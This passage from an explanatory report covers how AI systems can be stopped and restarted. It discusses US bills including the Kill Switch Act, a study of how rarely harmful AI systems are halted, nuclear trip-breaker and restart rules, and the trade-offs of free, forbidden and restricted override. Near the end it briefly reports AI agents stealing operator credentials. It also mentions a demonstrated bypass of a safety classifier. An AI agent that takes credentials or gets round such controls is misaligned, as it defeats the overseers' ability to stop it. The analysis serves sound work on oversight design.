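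On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance his bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses drug prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy rejected the proposal because he feared more delay. Paul also told reporters it would be "crazy" to regulate an entire industry in a day on the Senate floor, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026).

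Paul's example supports having a fallback more than it counts against having an off switch. A hospital can already turn off its prescription software, but doing so is dangerous if doctors have come to rely on it to catch harmful drug combinations and have nothing to replace it.

A third bill, the FRONTIER Act, would allow earlier intervention. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This could cover an unreleased model, which the Kill Switch Act would not. But officials would have to predict a catastrophe, which is harder to prove than a past incident, so a company could more easily dispute the order.

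None of these bills had become law by the start of December 2026. The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, and any bill not passed by early January must start again in the new Congress. Lieu will then chair the House Democratic caucus, and his party will control both chambers. But President Trump has dismissed the industry's own calls to slow down, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government.

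### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez tried to measure how often people stop AI systems that are doing harm. He began with about 1,400 recorded incidents and kept 1,213. Two language models from different laboratories coded each one independently, under rules he had fixed in advance. In about 80% of the incidents, or roughly 970, the system was not stopped.

The study also examined what was missing when a stop had been possible but did not happen. It was mostly legal or institutional authority for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly the technical means for physical harms and AI agents. This suggests that a stop button alone would do little about the first three kinds of harm, because nobody has clear authority to press it. For agents, a new legal power would do little unless companies first built a way to use it.

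The 80% is not the share of all dangerous situations in which nobody acts. A system that someone stops before it does harm may never become a recorded incident, so the records contain too few successful stops. The reports may also leave out a stop that did happen. If *r* is the true share of recorded incidents without a stop, and reports omit a share *o* of the stops that took place, then

**share coded as "no stop" = r + (1 − r) × o**

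If reports omit a fifth of all stops, a measured share of 80% corresponds to a true share of 75%. If they omit half, the true share is 60%. The general finding therefore holds even if reports omit many stops, but the exact figure changes.

Agreement between the two language models used as coders is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who work separately, because the studies of AI judges described earlier found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Both models might treat a company's promise to "address the issue" as a stop, or miss a stop described in vague terms. Setting the rules in advance prevents the researcher from adjusting them to suit the results, but it does not correct errors that both models make.

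Perez also surveyed forty laws, frameworks and other instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements on stopping. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when operation may resume. The count gives a voluntary framework the same weight as an EU law, so it is a poor measure of how many AI systems the binding rules cover. The lack of complete restart rules matters more, and the texts of the AI Act and the Kill Switch Act are consistent with that finding.

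He proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every point where someone could halt it, and emergency powers over the infrastructure it runs on. A cloud company could then cut off an agent whose developer could not or would not stop it, which would make the stop more independent of the developer. But one cloud account may run many services, so a stop at that level could also disable systems that are working properly.

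### What US reactor operators may override

US nuclear regulation is much more precise about overrides and restarts. Many reactors have literal circuit breakers, called trip breakers. When instruments detect a dangerous condition, such as too little water in a steam generator, the breakers cut power to the devices that hold up the control rods. The rods fall into the core and stop the chain reaction.

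IEEE 603, an engineering standard that federal regulations apply to reactor safety systems, requires a protective action to continue to completion once it has started, even if the reading that triggered it recovers. Only a deliberate action by an operator may then return the system to normal. LiteLLM's cooldown, by contrast, ends on a timer.

The standard also requires manual controls that start the protective actions and depend on as little equipment as possible. An operator who distrusts the instruments can therefore trip the reactor by hand. OpenAI's engineers lacked this kind of independent override in December 2024, when they needed access to the failed control plane in order to repair it.

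IEEE 603 still allows operators to intervene deliberately, which can go badly wrong. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, a valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. Emergency pumps started automatically, which was the right response. Working from misleading information, the operators misread their instruments, believed in good faith that the system held too much water, and reduced the flow. About half of the core melted.

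The most serious kind of override is one in which a nuclear plant departs from the conditions of its licence. Federal regulation (10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y)) allows this only in an emergency, when the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety and there is no obvious way to get adequate or equivalent protection within the licence. At an operating reactor, at least a licensed senior operator must approve the action beforehand. Under a separate rule, the plant must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within an hour if it departs from its technical specifications.

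Commercial pressure isn't a permitted reason, since avoiding an expensive shutdown doesn't protect the public. The approver also has a personal stake in the decision, because senior operators hold their own NRC licences. But the regulation doesn't require a second approver. In an emergency, waiting for another signature could do more harm than the extra check would prevent, so the NRC relies on a qualified person and a prompt report.

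The rules on restarting grew out of a failure at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. On 25 February 1983 the instruments signalled for an automatic trip (an emergency shutdown), but both trip breakers failed to open. An operator tripped the reactor by hand about 30 seconds later. Investigators found that the breakers had also failed three days earlier. Nobody had noticed because an operator had tripped the reactor by hand at almost the same moment as the automatic signal, and it had shut down as expected. The plant had then begun to start up again without a working automatic trip.

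In Generic Letter 83-28 (1983), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked every nuclear plant how it analyses an unplanned shutdown before restarting. Each plant had to describe its criteria for restarting and the responsibilities and authority of the reviewers. The same question is useful for an AI system because, without such a review, staff who stop a model by hand may never find out that the automatic breaker failed to trip.

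| Rule or case | Who may order a stop | Evidence needed | Conditions for restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (not yet applicable) | People whom the using organisation appoints | None for a voluntary stop | None |
| NIST, MANAGE 2.4 (voluntary) | People whom the organisation makes responsible | Results inconsistent with intended use | Playbook suggests setting criteria |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | DHS, after consulting two other officials | A covered incident has occurred | None |
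| Fable 5 order, June 2026 | Commerce Department | A demonstrated bypass; no published finding | Return in stages, after a new classifier blocked the bypass |
| US nuclear rules | Automatic system or operators | Set limits, or an operator's judgement | Deliberate reset, after a review against written criteria |

### The cases for free, forbidden and restricted override

A company that runs an AI system has to decide who may override its breaker. It could let anyone on the operating staff override it, forbid overrides entirely, or allow them only under certain conditions. The choice matters most for forced runs, in which someone keeps the system running after the breaker has tripped.

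Letting the person on duty override a circuit breaker without approval is attractive because that person often has information that the health check lacks. During Amazon's outage of October 2025, health checks wrongly took working servers out of service, and engineers were right to disable the checks. Each extra approval would have kept those servers out of service for longer. People who cannot override a safeguard may also try to remove it altogether, as F-16 pilots might have done if the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) had pulled up without reason.

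Forbidding overrides makes sense because people decide badly under pressure, and emergencies bring both pressure and misleading information. Engineers can choose a threshold calmly, test it and ask others to review it, but an operator can't do this at three in the morning with customers complaining. If nobody has the power to override, no manager can demand its use and no thief can steal it. FMVSS 127, the US standard on automatic emergency braking, follows this reasoning in forbidding a switch whose only function is to turn the system off.

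Restricted override is meant to keep the benefit of human knowledge while making hasty or dishonest decisions harder. The usual conditions are named roles, approval by two people, a time limit and a log. The EU's rules for algorithmic trading include most of these, and under the US market access rule, 15c3-5, the party being limited may not control the limit. The main argument against such conditions is that they can prevent an override when people need it most, because the second approver may be asleep or the approval system may be down along with the other systems.

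Four situations show the differences. In the last column, we assume that anyone on duty may force a stop but two people must approve a forced run.

| Situation | Free override | No override | Restricted override |
|---|---|---|---|
| False trip | One person ends it in minutes | It lasts until the check clears or engineers repair it | It ends once two people agree |
| Failure that the check misses | Anyone on duty can stop the system | Nobody can stop it if the ban includes forced stops | Anyone on duty can stop the system |
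| Commercial pressure | One employee has to give way | Managers can only press for a looser threshold | Two people have to give way |
| Stolen credential | Any operator's account is enough | There is no override account, but a thief may change the settings | A thief needs two accounts for a forced run, but one for a forced stop |

A ban on every override would leave people unable to step in when the health check misses a failure. In August 2025, Anthropic's servers gave poor answers without reporting errors, and people had to find the faults and withdraw the changes that caused them. A company that wants a ban should apply it only to overrides that force a system to run despite a failed check.

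Requiring a second approver does the most harm after a false trip, when it can keep a healthy system off. Suppose the breaker trips 100 times and half of the trips are false. A single approver correctly releases 90% of the false trips but also wrongly releases 30% of the real ones, which returns 45 healthy systems and 15 faulty ones to service. If two people must agree and they judge independently, about 40 healthy systems return and only 4 or 5 faulty ones. The second approver therefore prevents about ten dangerous restarts but prolongs four or five false alarms. On these numbers, ignoring the time spent waiting, two approvals are worthwhile unless keeping a healthy system off does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as returning a faulty one.

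The approvers will not be fully independent if they read the same dashboard or if one reports to the other. If the second approver accepts half of the first one's mistakes, 7 or 8 faulty systems return to service, compared with 4 or 5 if the two were independent and 15 if there were only one approver. A company can make the second approval more independent by asking that person to look at the evidence before hearing the first person's opinion.

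Commercial pressure is a reason to choose the second approver from outside the team that loses revenue, since two approvers from that team would both feel it. At the shop, the head of customer service may want the AI back before a sale weekend because the staff cannot answer everyone. A colleague in charge of refunds would have reason to be careful, because the refunds team would deal with the consequences of wrong advice.

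For stolen credentials, the number of accounts matters a great deal. If 200 employees can override the breaker, and each account has an independent 0.5% chance of theft in a year, the chance that a thief gets at least one is

**1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%**

If only six named people can force a run, the chance that a thief can do so falls to about 3%. Requiring two of those six accounts lowers it to about 0.04%. The last figure is too low, because someone who breaks into the login system may get all six accounts at once. An AI agent can also be the thief, as OpenAI's agents were in July 2026. Approval for a forced run should therefore depend partly on something the agent cannot read, such as a physical key that a person has to touch.

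Someone who steals one account could still force a stop, which is mostly a nuisance if the system has a good fallback. If the system controls something that cannot safely halt, a malicious stop may be as dangerous as a malicious restart, so both need protection. The company could then let one person switch the system to its fallback but require two people to shut everything down.

A forced stop should last until someone approves a restart, but an override that forces the system to run should expire soon. Suppose the shop forces its model to run while 20% of its answers are wrong, and it receives 1,000 questions a day. If the override lasts two hours, about 17 customers get a wrong answer. If someone forgets to end it over a 60-hour weekend, about 500 do. Staff who still believe the alarm is false can renew the override after looking at the evidence again.

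The log should record who approved the override, when, why and on what evidence, and neither the approvers nor the AI should be able to change it. The log cannot prevent a bad decision, but after a few months the shop can use it to count how many forced runs turned out to be right. If nearly all of them were, the check is probably too sensitive and needs repair. The approvers need better information or less power if many were wrong.

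Restricted override is the best choice for most AI services, where a fallback can keep the service running while a second person reviews the evidence. The case for it is weaker where waiting is dangerous, and there one qualified person should be able to act alone and report it immediately, as in the nuclear rule. Where nobody has time to judge, as in the last second before a car crash, override hardly matters and the automatic system has to be good enough without human help.

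Even when an operator has permission to override, someone has to identify the fault and test the repair under the conditions that caused the failure before the system restarts. The system should then return to service in stages, with approval from someone other than the person who made the repair. If the government ordered the shutdown, the company also needs to know what it must do for the government to lift the order. One more clause in the Kill Switch Act could provide this by requiring each order to state the fault, the test for lifting the order and a review date.
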